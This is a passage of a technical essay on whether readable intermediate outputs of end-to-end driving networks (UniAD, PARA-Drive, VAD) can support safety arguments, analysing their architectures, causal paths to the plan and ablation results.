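# Intermediate Outputs of End-to-End Driving Models as Safety Evidence

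## Intermediate outputs, auxiliary heads and the black-box claim

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path for the car. Many such models also produce intermediate outputs that a person can read, such as boxes around other road users, a map of the lanes, forecasts of where everyone will go, and sometimes a sentence of explanation. A manufacturer would like to use these outputs as evidence that its car is safe, as engineers have long used the internal records of conventional driving software. Whether that works depends on how the model computes its path, because a network can draw a correct box around a pedestrian without using that box to plan the path.

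### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

A modular stack divides the driving task among separate programs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The detector takes the camera images and outputs a box labelled "pedestrian", with a size and a position 18 metres ahead at the edge of the lane. The tracker links that box to boxes from earlier frames to calculate her velocity. The forecaster uses the velocity to predict that she will be in the lane in about a second. The planner then uses the list of objects, the forecasts and the lane geometry to compute a trajectory that brakes. A specification for each hand-over fixes which quantities are passed, their units and the permitted error. An engineer can therefore test the detector alone on images with known pedestrians, and test the planner on invented pedestrians without a camera.

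The same interfaces help identify what went wrong after a failure. In *AI Transparency*, an essay for the self-driving truck company Aurora, Bagnell (2024) asks whether a vehicle that fails to move off at a green light missed the signal, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver or made a bad decision. For a car that does not brake at the van, the log would likewise show a missing box, a wrong speed, a forecast that she would wait, or a planner that accepted too small a margin.

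*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the interfaces between modules as brittle: developers tune detectors to scores that have little to do with planning, and planners work from abstractions that discard much of what the sensors recorded. If the pedestrian's feet are visible under the van but the detector outputs no box, the planner receives no information about them. Errors also accumulate as they pass from module to module (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024, *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, recalled that Tesla had kept to modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because it found human values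 so hard to write as code.

In its narrowest sense, "end-to-end" describes a network that maps pixels directly to a steering angle. Most authors now use the term more loosely. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) already applied it to any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of its outputs or the number of training stages. Bagnell notes an even weaker usage, in which the term means only that training signals can in principle flow through the entire system, even if developers train it as distinct modules. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end when its parts learn together to improve the final plan, and they observe that many influential models keep considerable internal structure.

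Part of the reason is that structure makes learning easier. A recorded trajectory gives the network only a handful of numbers per scene, and scenes in which a driver brakes for someone behind a van are rare, whereas box labels provide information about every road user in every frame. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) formalised this intuition by constructing cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training on meaningful components. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) traces both the poor interpretability and the difficult optimisation of early end-to-end models to the absence of detection, mapping and forecasting tasks. The amount of structure still varies widely. UniAD, an influential 2023 design, has modules for tracking, mapping,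 forecasting and occupancy, while the model in *AutoE2E* (2026) has a single extra task, reconstructing the route, and otherwise plans directly from its camera features.

### Inside the network

Between the camera input and the driving plan, the network computes latent features, which are vectors or grids of numbers with no assigned meaning. Two kinds are common in driving models. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature is a top-down grid of vectors onto which the network maps information from the camera images, so that one cell corresponds to the patch of road beside the van. A query is a single latent vector that represents one thing, such as the pedestrian, a lane boundary or the car itself (the "ego vehicle"), and that one part of the network passes to the next. A query for the pedestrian may encode her position, but also her posture, the van, or a pattern that no engineer has thought of.

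Occupancy is a readable output. It is another top-down grid, in which each cell shows whether something will be there at a given future moment, either as a yes or no or as a probability. For the pedestrian, the cells at the van's corner are occupied now, and the cells in the lane are occupied a second later. Occupancy doesn't require classifying the object, so it is useful for objects that fit no label.

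An auxiliary head is a part of the network that decodes latent features into an intermediate output of this sort, and auxiliary supervision is the practice of training the shared network on labels for these outputs in addition to the driving objective. The training minimises a joint loss:

L = L_plan + Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ

Here L_plan measures how far the planned trajectory lies from the desired one, usually the path a human driver took. Each Lᵢ measures the error of one head against its labels, for instance how badly the box head missed the pedestrian, and the weight wᵢ fixes how much that error counts. Training changes every parameter in the direction that lowers L. For the parameters θ of the shared network, that direction comes from the gradient

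∂L/∂θ = ∂L_plan/∂θ + Σᵢ wᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂θ

When the box head decodes boxes from the shared features, its loss contributes to the gradient that updates those features, whether or not the planner reads the boxes. Developers can block this gradient, in which case the head learns to decode the features without altering them. Otherwise, if the head misses a pedestrian during training, the update pushes the shared features to represent the pedestrian more distinctly. A planner that works from those features may then brake better, even though it never receives a box.

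When the planner does not read a head's output, the gradient of the planning loss with respect to the head's parameters, ∂L_plan/∂φᵢ, is zero. The driving objective then does not train the head, and an engineer could delete the head after training without changing any planned trajectory. When the planner does read the output, the driving objective also trains the head and can pull its output away from what the label means. Two models can therefore have the same loss formula, labels and detection accuracy, even though the detected boxes affect how the car drives in only one of them.

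### How developers evaluate a model and argue that it is safe

In open-loop evaluation, developers compare the planned trajectory with a recording of human driving, without carrying out the plan. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but Guan and colleagues warn that distance from the recording often fails to capture collision avoidance or recovery from the model's own mistakes. At 30 km/h, braking half a second late for the pedestrian adds about four metres to the stopping distance. That can decide whether the car hits her, but it barely changes an average over thousands of uneventful scenes.

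In closed-loop evaluation the model drives, usually in simulation, and its actions change what it sees next. If it brakes late, a pedestrian ahead is closer in the next frame. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replayed data to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lydia Gauerhof, in a doctoral thesis on machine-learned functions, requires it to show that the properties which ensure safety hold and that the causes of failure are adequately mitigated. For a modular stack, the claim "the car stops for pedestrians who emerge from behind obstacles" breaks down into claims about the detector, the forecaster and the planner, each with its own tests. For an end-to-end model,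 the usual evidence comes from a cycle of testing and patching, according to *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026). Gathering such evidence takes a lot of driving when the failures of interest are rare. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, estimate that validating performance statistically would take billions of miles, which is why they and much of the industry turned to simulation.

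### The claim that only black-box testing remains

Black-box testing judges a system only by its inputs and driving behaviour. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which an autopilot drives a simulated car through chosen scenarios and a procedure called an oracle decides whether its driving was acceptable. The black-box claim is that a stack learned end to end cannot be tested in any other way.

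Some versions of the black-box claim cover every deep network. In *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, Utesch, Brandies and colleagues (2020) wrote that "the decision logic is hidden from external review". They proposed testing driving systems with behavioural experiments like those psychologists run on people, along with supervised drives and attempts to provoke errors. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University made the point about stop-sign recognition, saying that all you find inside the model is "statistical numbers". But this reasoning applies equally to the detector in a modular stack, which is usually a deep network too. Engineers cannot follow the detector's weights either, but they still test it because its output has a specification.

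Other versions of the black-box claim concern the missing interfaces. Bagnell writes that when a model has "undifferentiated internals", "the only recourse is to attempt to find more training data, retrain, and hope". Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden told the journalist Junko Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong becomes "just short of impossible". Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) say in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* that driving cannot rely fully on black-box systems because these are "not currently certifiable for safety". Waymo's vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar", though Waymo has a long head start and therefore a commercial interest in where that bar is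 set.

Several of the same people deny the black-box claim for models with internal structure. Bagnell writes of Aurora's own system, which makes internal predictions such as the state of a traffic light, that "We can check these internal states and root cause a failure". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end and passes learned vectors between its components. The model also outputs objects and road elements, which allow "correctness and safety validation at inference time", that is, while the car drives. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies a hazard analysis to the perception, prediction and planning modules inside an end-to-end model, and claims that this is "decomposing" the black box. Mathias Pillin of Bosch was "deeply convinced" that cars need "a structured architecture in the middle". Yoshida reports that someone in the audience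 asked how interpretable the interfaces in that middle were and got no good answer.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test driving systems, 20 of whom worked on end-to-end ones. Of these 20, 65 per cent used black-box testing, 50 per cent used grey-box testing (partial access to the internals) and none used white-box testing (full access); respondents could choose several answers. Liao and colleagues suggest that the grey-box work may include checks on intermediate layers, but say its depth is limited. Twenty people is a small sample. About 90 per cent of those who tested complete modular systems also used black-box methods, so black-box testing of the entire car is not unique to end-to-end models, though modular testers also have tests of the parts.

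Formal bounds can also address the black-box claim without requiring readable intermediate outputs. *Testing Between the Test Cases* computes such bounds on a steering network's commands across a range of disturbances, including strengths that no test drive sampled. The demonstration so far covers only steering, with one camera on two simulated roads.

For intermediate outputs, the black-box claim comes down to three premises about what lies inside the model:

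- Meaning: no internal quantity has a specified meaning.
- Separate testing: no internal quantity can be tested apart from the driving.
- Bearing: no internal quantity that an engineer could specify and test bears on the plan.

Auxiliary heads refute the premises about meaning and separate testing, at least for their own outputs. The labelling rules define what a pedestrian box means, and anyone with labelled images can count how often the head misses a pedestrian. The premise about bearing on the plan is harder to dismiss. Boxes may not influence the plan, and the queries and BEV features that plainly do have no specified meaning. A model could therefore contain no quantity that is both meaningful and influential, in which case the black-box claim would hold even if the boxes were well tested.

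### Three causal diagrams

Three diagrams cover the ways an intermediate output can relate to the plan. They use the box around the pedestrian at the van as an example, but a forecast, an occupancy grid or a written rationale could take its place.

In the sole-path diagram, the output lies on the only route to the plan:

```
camera ──> features ──> box ──> plan
```

In the several-paths diagram, the planner reads the box and also receives the features directly:

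```
camera ──> features ──> box ──> plan
               │                 ▲
               └─────────────────┘
```

In the common-cause diagram, the features give rise to both, and neither affects the other:

```
camera ──> features ──> box
               │
               └──────> plan
```

A constraining output is one that the planner reads, so changing it alone changes the plan. An accompanying output, such as the box in the common-cause diagram, is decoded by a head from features that the planner also uses, but the planner never reads it. A bypass is any route by which sensor information reaches the plan without passing through the output, such as the lower arrow in the last two diagrams.

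Watching the car drive often isn't enough to tell the diagrams apart. Under all three, the box disappears and the car fails to brake when low sun washes the pedestrian out of the features, and the box appears and the car brakes on a clear day. An engineer can distinguish the diagrams by deleting the box, holding the images and features fixed, and recomputing the plan. Under the sole-path diagram, the planner no longer receives any information about the pedestrian and the car drives on, whereas under the common-cause diagram the trajectory stays exactly the same.

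Separate tests also depend on the sole path for their full value. Bagnell argues that a check on a traffic-light model need not cover every combination of surrounding vehicles, so verification takes exponentially less data. With 50 ways a pedestrian can look and 50 traffic situations, testing the detector and planner separately takes 100 cases, while testing them jointly takes 2,500. The saving is valid only if the pedestrian's appearance can reach the planner only through the box, and if the box carries no more than its stated content. A bypass breaks the first condition, because the planner might handle a box correctly in every test and then respond on the road to something in the features, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat.

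When several paths lead to the planner, deleting the box can have any effect from none to a complete failure to brake, depending on how strongly training makes the plan depend on each path the architecture provides. The box head decodes its boxes from the features, so the features already contain whatever the camera contributed to the box. Training can therefore produce a planner that has access to both but doesn't use the box at all.

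## How UniAD carries perception into the plan

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presented UniAD, a camera-based model that reproduces most of a modular stack inside one network. Its tracking, mapping, forecasting and occupancy modules each have a readable output, but they mostly pass queries to one another instead of boxes or maps. Hu and colleagues chose queries partly because a query draws on a wider area of the scene than a box does, which reduces the effect of upstream errors.

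### From the cameras to the forecasts

UniAD's bird's-eye-view (BEV) encoder, which comes from an earlier detector called BEVFormer, turns the car's camera images into a BEV feature, a grid of 200 by 200 cells covering a square about 102 metres across. Each cell is about half a metre wide and holds 256 numbers.

The later modules extract information from this grid by attention, an operation that takes a weighted average of many vectors. In its standard form:

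output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√n) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√n)

The module computes a vector q, of length n, from its query. It also computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each vector it reads. The weights aⱼ add up to one. A query for the pedestrian might give most of its weight to the cells at the van's corner.

TrackFormer, the detection and tracking module, starts each frame with queries for new objects and adds the queries it has kept from earlier frames. A head decodes a box and a class score from each query, and the query passes to the next module only if its score is high enough. Hu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for new objects, and the model drops a tracked object once its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. If the pedestrian scores 0.38 when she first appears, the forecaster receives no query for her. If the model was already tracking her before she walked behind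 the van, her query survives a short occlusion. The decoded score therefore affects the plan's inputs by determining which latent features pass downstream.

MapFormer has 300 queries for lanes, boundaries and crossings, and one for the drivable area. It passes the 300 queries to later modules, but not the map it decodes from them. It doesn't pass on the drivable-area query either, so the drivable area on an engineer's screen is an accompanying output that the planner doesn't use.

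MotionFormer forecasts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. Its queries attend to the other agents' queries and to the map queries, but the module also uses decoded numbers. It begins with six typical end points, called anchors, which Hu and colleagues found by clustering recorded trajectories. It then places them in the scene using each agent's detected heading and location:

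I_scene = R · I_agent + T

R rotates the anchor by the heading and T shifts it to the location. Suppose the pedestrian stands 18 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right of the car's centre line, facing left across the road. An anchor 4 metres in front of her lands 2 metres to the left of the centre line, on the far side of the car's path. If the box has her heading reversed, the same anchor lands 6 metres to the right, away from the road. The query may still contain evidence of which way she is facing, so the network may be able to correct the error, but the architecture does not guarantee that it will.

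MotionFormer uses decoded numbers in another way too. Each of its three layers outputs a provisional end point for every path, and the next layer samples the BEV feature around that point, so a bad intermediate forecast can make the next layer sample the wrong part of the scene. No later module receives the last layer's forecasts, which are the ones an engineer would see. OccFormer and the planner receive the queries from which those forecasts are decoded.

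The forecasts' training labels also differ slightly from recorded motion. When a detected position is a little off, a forecast forced to join the recorded path would swerve implausibly, so Hu and colleagues smooth the target path so that it is physically feasible from the detected position. Tests of the forecasts against recordings need to allow for this difference.

The car's ego query passes through TrackFormer and MotionFormer alongside the other queries. In MotionFormer it attends to the pedestrian's query, so information about her can reach the planner even though the planner never receives her box or forecast.

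### Occupancy and the planner

OccFormer predicts occupancy for the present and for four future moments, half a second apart. It combines the BEV feature with each agent's track query, motion query and encoded position. It then computes one grid per agent:

O = U · F

U has one row of numbers for each agent, and F has one column for each cell. The model marks a cell as belonging to an agent when the agent's row and the cell's column match well. OccFormer then merges the agents' grids into one grid for the planner.

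An object without a query has no row in U, so it normally adds nothing to the occupancy grid. If TrackFormer drops the pedestrian, she disappears from the occupancy output as well. UniAD's occupancy output therefore depends on the tracker recognising an object first, although occupancy can in principle represent objects that fit no label.

The planner combines the ego query with a learned vector for the navigation command (left, right or straight on). The plan query then attends directly to the whole BEV feature through three layers, and a final head decodes six waypoints for the next three seconds. This attention bypasses the intermediate outputs, so any traces of the pedestrian in the BEV feature can change the waypoints even when no box, forecast or occupied cell represents her.

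The plan also depends on the car's own motion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the official UniAD code feeds the car's status, such as its speed, into the BEV module. When they reproduced the model without that input, the planned trajectory's average distance from the human trajectory rose from 0.66 to 1.03 metres. An engineer could not tell from the perception outputs how much the plan depends on the car's status.

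The following table lists what each module passes to the next.

| Hand-over | Latent features | Decoded or explicit values |
|---|---|---|
| BEV encoder to TrackFormer and MapFormer | BEV feature | None |
| TrackFormer to MotionFormer | Agent queries and ego query | Location and heading; class scores select the queries |
| MapFormer to MotionFormer | Map queries | An encoding of position |
| BEV encoder to MotionFormer | BEV feature | None |
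| TrackFormer and MotionFormer to OccFormer | Track and motion queries | An encoding of agent positions |
| BEV encoder to OccFormer | BEV feature | None |
| TrackFormer and MotionFormer to planner | Ego queries | None |
| BEV encoder to planner | BEV feature | None |
| OccFormer to the final adjustment of the plan | None | Occupancy grid |

These hand-overs differ greatly in size. The plan has 12 numbers. A box has about ten, for its position, dimensions, heading and velocity, and an agent query has 256. In a scene with 30 road users, the boxes would total about 300 numbers and the agent queries 7,680. The BEV feature, which is the planner's direct input, has 200 × 200 × 256, or 10.24 million, more than a thousand times as many as all the agent queries together.

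The count of numbers is only a rough guide to how much information an interface carries, since neighbouring cells overlap in content and the planner may use very little of the grid. The count is more useful for judging what an interface can exclude. A query or a single BEV cell has ample room to encode the colour of the pedestrian's coat. Ten numbers with fixed meanings leave little room for such details, though even a nominally readable output can carry extra information, a problem known as leakage.

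Hu and colleagues train UniAD in two stages. They start from BEVFormer's weights and first train the perception modules. They then freeze the BEV encoder and train everything after it, including the planner. The planning loss therefore never changes the BEV feature, whose contents come from perception training. The planner can still learn to use anything in that feature, including patterns that no head decodes.

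### The occupancy optimiser

The occupancy grid is the only output that the model applies directly to the finished waypoints. After the planner has produced a trajectory τ̂, an optimiser looks for a nearby trajectory τ that stays further from occupied cells. It minimises

f(τ) = λ_coord ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ_obs Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

where

D(τₜ, Oₜ) = Σ 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−rᵢ²/(2σ²))

The sum in D runs over the occupied cells within a distance d of the waypoint τₜ, and rᵢ is the distance to the i-th of those cells. The first term of f keeps the trajectory close to the original plan, while the second pushes it away from occupied cells. The paper's supplement gives d = 5, σ = 1, λ_coord = 1 and λ_obs = 5.

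Suppose that one waypoint lies 1 metre to the side of a single occupied cell, where the model has placed the pedestrian, and that no other waypoint has an occupied cell nearby. The weighted collision term is 5 × 0.399 × e^(−0.5), or about 1.21. Moving the waypoint 0.5 metres further away lowers this term by about 0.56, and moving it 1 metre lowers it by about 0.94. But the first term adds 0.5 for the shorter move and 1.0 for the longer one, so the shorter move lowers the total by 0.06 and the longer one raises it by 0.06. The total is lowest when the waypoint moves about 0.46 metres, so the optimiser moves it that far.

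UniAD's formula for adjusting the plan weighs closeness to occupied cells against departure from the original plan, so it does not automatically reject a trajectory that comes too close to an occupied cell. It measures distance from a single point on the car and has no term for the car's outline. If a waypoint is 1.5 metres from an occupied cell, there may be a narrow gap when the cell is to the side, but a cell straight ahead of the car's centre is under the bonnet. The collision term also grows with the number of occupied cells. A parked car covers about thirty cells and a pedestrian perhaps one or two, so the parked car usually produces a larger collision term at the same distance.

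If the pedestrian is missing from the grid, she adds nothing to the collision term. With no other occupied cells nearby, the optimiser returns the original plan. If an engineer deleted her cell and held everything else fixed, the waypoint in the example above would move back by 0.46 metres. Any braking the planner had already built into τ̂ would remain.

By the definition in the previous section, occupancy is a constraining output in UniAD, though a weak one. UniAD uses predicted occupancy to correct a trajectory it has already computed, while other planners use it as a main basis for choosing between trajectories. The correction is also incomplete because the occupancy grids extend two seconds ahead and the plan extends three, so the last two waypoints have no grids for their times.

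Hu and colleagues run the optimiser only at inference, when the trained model drives or is evaluated. The planning loss therefore does not train OccFormer through the optimiser and cannot pull the grid away from its labels that way. This helps the grid keep its stated meaning.

### What the ablations measured

Hu and colleagues tested the value of the intermediate tasks through ablation, training versions of the model with different sets of modules. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, and open-loop evaluation, which is weak evidence of how a car would drive. They measured the average distance between the planned and human trajectories, and the collision rate, meaning how often the planned trajectory overlapped other road users in the recording.

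| Version | Distance (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no intermediate tasks | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| Tracking, mapping and forecasting, without occupancy | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All tasks, connected as in UniAD | 1.004 | 0.430 |
| All tasks, as separate heads on a shared backbone | 1.154 | 0.941 |

The collision rate is 44 per cent lower with all the tasks connected than with none. Hu and colleagues conclude that forecasting and occupancy are both "required for a safe planning objective". The version with separate heads has the same kinds of labels but scores worse than the planner that had none of the tasks, so extra labels alone did not help in that design. The way the modules connect appears to matter, which suggests that the queries carry useful information to the planner, but this provides little evidence about the boxes an engineer can read.

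A second ablation varied the planner. Without direct attention to the BEV feature, the collision rate averaged 1.03 per cent across the one-, two- and three-second marks. Adding the attention lowered it to 0.88 per cent, and adding a training penalty for collisions lowered it to 0.73 per cent. The optimiser lowered it further, to 0.53 per cent, but the distance from the human trajectory rose from 1.07 to 1.15 metres. The optimiser runs only at inference and needs no retraining, so this last comparison comes closest to an intervention on a finished model. It is the paper's best evidence that a readable output changes UniAD's plan.

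The optimiser's contribution to the task ablation is less clear. It could not have run in the two versions without an occupancy head, and Hu and colleagues do not state whether it ran in the full model. They describe the scores in the task ablation as averages across the planning horizon. If that means all six waypoints, interpolating between the scores from the second ablation gives roughly 0.45 per cent and 1.00 metres with the optimiser, and 0.62 per cent and 0.93 metres without it. The published figures of 0.430 per cent and 1.004 metres are much closer to the first pair, so the optimiser was probably on. On this estimate, it accounts for about half of the fall from 0.773 to 0.430 per cent.

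UniAD's retraining ablations are harder to interpret because each version is a separate network with its own weights. Removing the tracking task removes the boxes along with their labels, their gradients and the queries that TrackFormer would have passed on. Any of these could have changed the plan. Developers can use a retraining ablation to decide whether a task is worth including, but it doesn't show an assurance engineer whether the finished car brakes because of the box in its log.

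An experiment on SparseDrive, a later model that also combines perception, forecasting and planning, illustrates the difficulty. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) replaced the standard loss for the model's boxes with a safety-oriented one and retrained it. Averaged over ten trainings, the planned collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, even though the standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.43 to 51.46. The planner may have benefited from boxes that were better in the ways that matter for safety, or from changes the new loss made to shared features. The collision rate alone doesn't show which. Averaging over ten trainings does at least reduce the influence of chance, whereas Hu and colleagues give a single figure for each version of UniAD.

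Hu and colleagues load the full UniAD model with weights from BEVFormer, which had already learned to detect objects. It is unclear whether the version without intermediate tasks started from the same weights. If it did, its training still relied on perception labels, even though it had no perception heads. Hu and colleagues also cut the main training stage for the ablations from 20 passes through the data to 8.

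Results from later planners weaken the claim that the tasks are necessary, at least by these open-loop measures. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a model with no auxiliary tasks that had an average error 0.28 metres lower than UniAD's and about half its collision rate. A simple planner that Li and colleagues trained without perception labels also beat UniAD on distance error and collisions when neither model received the car's speed. However, its trajectories crossed the kerb in 4.26 per cent of cases, compared with 1.93 per cent for UniAD, so UniAD's perception training may have helped in a way that the usual scores don't measure.

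The scores also depend heavily on how they are measured. Hu and colleagues reported an average collision rate of 0.31 per cent for the main model, while Li and colleagues measured 0.62 per cent for the official release on a finer grid. OpenDriveLab, which maintains UniAD, now reports 0.29 per cent for version 2.0. In closed-loop tests built around imminent collisions, *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports a collision rate of 66.7 per cent for UniAD.

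### Sensible plans without detections

The supplement to the UniAD paper shows a case where perception fails but the plan remains reasonable. A car approaches an intersection at high speed from far away. TrackFormer misses it in one frame and detects it in the next. It misses a second car, which is standing still to give way, in both frames. The planner's attention weights are high at both cars' positions, even where TrackFormer outputs no box.

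Hu and colleagues regard this as a strength, and it would be an advantage over a planner that receives only boxes. They write in the supplement that it "demonstrates the robustness of UniAD", and one of their slides has the heading "Recover from Upstream Errors". They repeated the point in an interview for the computer vision conference CVPR, *Insights into Top Paper Nominee, "Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving"* (2023), where they also described UniAD as more interpretable than earlier end-to-end models.

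An assurance engineer may read the same example as evidence that information can reach the planner without passing through the detected boxes. If the planner can respond to a car that has no box, then a missing box does not explain the planner's behaviour, and a log of boxes is an incomplete record of what affected the plan. The occupancy optimiser is unlikely to be the source of such a response, because a car without a query normally has no occupied cells. If information about the missed cars did reach the plan, it probably came through the BEV feature, either by direct attention or through the ego query.

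Both readings assume that the missed cars affected the plan, but the attention weights don't prove it. A high weight means that a cell's vector contributed heavily to one average inside the planner, and later layers may have discarded that contribution. The plan may also have been reasonable for another reason, especially for the stationary car, which was giving way and may have required no reaction. A stronger test would replace the BEV cells around the missed car with values from an empty stretch of road and recompute the plan, but Hu and colleagues don't report one.

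Even if the recovery is real, the bypass is not an independent backup, because TrackFormer and the planner both work from the same BEV feature. If a road user is missing from that feature, neither module can account for it. Hu and colleagues write that UniAD's failures occur mainly in rare situations "where all modules are affected". In one of their examples, a large white trailer fills the road and the tracker gets its size wrong. In another, on a dark and narrow street, the planner is too cautious about an oncoming vehicle. For the second case, they suggest reducing the weight on the collision loss and strengthening the constraints from the road boundary. The first change would require retraining the planner, and neither involves correcting a box.

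## Designs whose perception heads can be switched off

UniAD's planner attends to the whole BEV feature and also receives an ego query that has passed through the tracking and forecasting modules. In *PARA-Drive* (CVPR 2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues tested which of these connections the planner needs by adding and removing links between UniAD's modules. They ended with a design whose planner receives nothing from the perception modules.

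### PARA-Drive

PARA-Drive computes a BEV feature from the current camera images and one stored earlier frame. Four modules use this feature in parallel: mapping, tracking with forecasting, occupancy, and planning. The planner uses the BEV feature much as UniAD's does, but without an ego query from the other modules. It can also receive the car's speed and recent path. Weng and colleagues train all the modules together. After training, an engineer can switch off the three perception modules or run them less often than the planner.

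By Weng and colleagues' measure, some of UniAD's connections made its plans worse. Removing the link from the map queries to the forecaster lowered the collision rate from 0.40 to 0.30 per cent, and removing the occupancy optimiser instead lowered it to 0.16 per cent. Removing both lowered it to 0.13 per cent and reduced the average distance from the human trajectory from 0.83 to 0.53 metres. The optimiser adjusts the finished waypoints using predicted occupancy, the only readable output that acts on them directly. Hu and colleagues had found that the optimiser reduced collisions, but Weng and colleagues report that it often produces zigzag paths near several objects.

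The two groups also measured collisions differently. Under UniAD's protocol, even the recorded human trajectories appeared to collide 0.38 per cent of the time, because the protocol ignored which way the car was pointing and used half-metre cells. It also left out collisions with pedestrians. After Weng and colleagues corrected the geometry, adding pedestrians raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.08 to 0.40 per cent.

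A further experiment cut the planner off from the BEV feature and gave it the results of one perception module at a time, either as a decoded output or as latent queries. When the planner received only the navigation command, the collision rate was 5.88 per cent and the distance was 4.66 metres.

| Module supplying the planner | Decoded output | Latent queries |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and forecasting | 0.97%, 1.10 m | 0.14%, 0.54 m |
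| Mapping | 1.22%, 1.59 m | 0.20%, 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85%, 3.26 m | 0.38%, 0.78 m |

This directly measures how much planning performance one architecture loses by using a readable interface. A planner that received only boxes strayed twice as far from the human trajectory as one that received the matching queries, and its collision rate was about seven times as high. The mapping row is odd because a planner that received map queries, and nothing from the tracker, still collided in only 0.20 per cent of cases. The map queries may carry information about traffic, since they attend to the same BEV feature as everything else, or a planner may need little knowledge of traffic to score well. A planner with no cameras, working only from the car's own motion, also scored 0.20 per cent, which supports the second explanation.

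Weng and colleagues also retrained the model without one perception module at a time, using a planner that read only the BEV feature. Leaving out occupancy raised the collision rate from 0.20 to 0.64 per cent, and leaving out forecasting raised it to 0.60 per cent. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but the share of waypoints in the wrong lane rose from 1.20 to 3.03 per cent. The heads therefore helped the planner during training, although the planner never read their outputs.

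Switching the heads off after training leaves the weights unchanged, and the architecture implies that the waypoints would be identical. Weng and colleagues give no separate planning score for this configuration, but they report that it runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD's base version. Some of that gain may come from other differences between the two models.

### What follows when a head is removable

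Let E be the encoder, H the box head and P the planner. In PARA-Drive,

z = E(images), box = H(z), plan = P(z, command)

This is the common-cause diagram, and the inference from it has three steps:

1. With the weights and the images fixed, the encoder computes the same features z whether or not H runs.
2. The planner's only inputs are z and the command, so it computes the same waypoints.
3. No intervention on the box changes the plan, so the box is an accompanying output for that plan, however accurate it is.

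The first step requires that H pass nothing to the next frame. Many models keep a memory of tracked objects. If a box's score determines which objects enter that memory, deleting H does not affect the current plan but can change the next one.

An accompanying output still provides evidence about the features. A box around the pedestrian at the van, at the right place and time, indicates that z contains information about her, because H has no other source. The planner can then access that information but may not use it. A missing box is weaker evidence, since the head may have failed to decode something that is present in z.

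Whether an output is accompanying or constraining also depends on what uses it. Suppose a separate monitor brakes the car whenever the planned path crosses a cell that the occupancy head marks as occupied. Deleting the head would still leave the planner's waypoints unchanged, but the monitor would no longer brake the car. The occupancy grid would then be an accompanying output for the plan and a constraining output for the car's motion.

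Weng and colleagues claim that PARA-Drive gains its speed "without compromising on interpretability or safety". The interpretability claim is well supported if it means that the heads are accurate. When both models use the same image network, PARA-Drive scores 0.48 on detection against UniAD's 0.50, and slightly higher than UniAD on road mapping and occupancy. But an engineer can learn less about why the car braked from PARA-Drive's heads than from UniAD's, because in UniAD at least the occupancy grid can move a waypoint.

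The safety argument for PARA-Drive rests partly on faster replanning and partly on the option of running the perception heads for safety checks. Guan and colleagues likewise think BEV, occupancy and vector outputs are useful for planning mainly because their geometry can be checked against maps, road users and free space. But PARA-Drive has no component that makes such a check. If one were added and the occupancy head ran once a second to save computation, a car at 30 km/h would travel about eight metres between checks.

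Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the driving evidence for the safety claim is open-loop. PARA-Drive's collision rate over the full test set is 0.17 per cent, less than half of UniAD's. But on the 686 harder frames, where the car turns or changes lane, PARA-Drive's rate three seconds ahead is 0.72 per cent and UniAD's is 0.73 per cent, or about five frames each.

### Vectorised and sparse designs

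*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents its model as a faster alternative to UniAD. The model represents road users and map elements as vectors instead of dense grids. Its ego query attends first to the agent queries and then to the map queries, and a small network turns the result into waypoints. The planner can also receive the car's speed and other status, but unlike PARA-Drive's planner, it has no direct connection to the BEV feature.

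VAD's planner encodes each agent's decoded position in its attention step, so moving the pedestrian's decoded position can change the plan even if her query stays the same. An engineer therefore could not remove the part of the box head that computes positions, but could remove the decoded forecasts and box sizes, because the planner receives the agent queries instead.

This may seem surprising, since Jiang and colleagues describe the forecasts as "explicit instance-level planning constraints". These constraints are penalties in the training loss. For each future moment and each direction, the collision penalty is

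loss = δ − d if d < δ, and 0 otherwise

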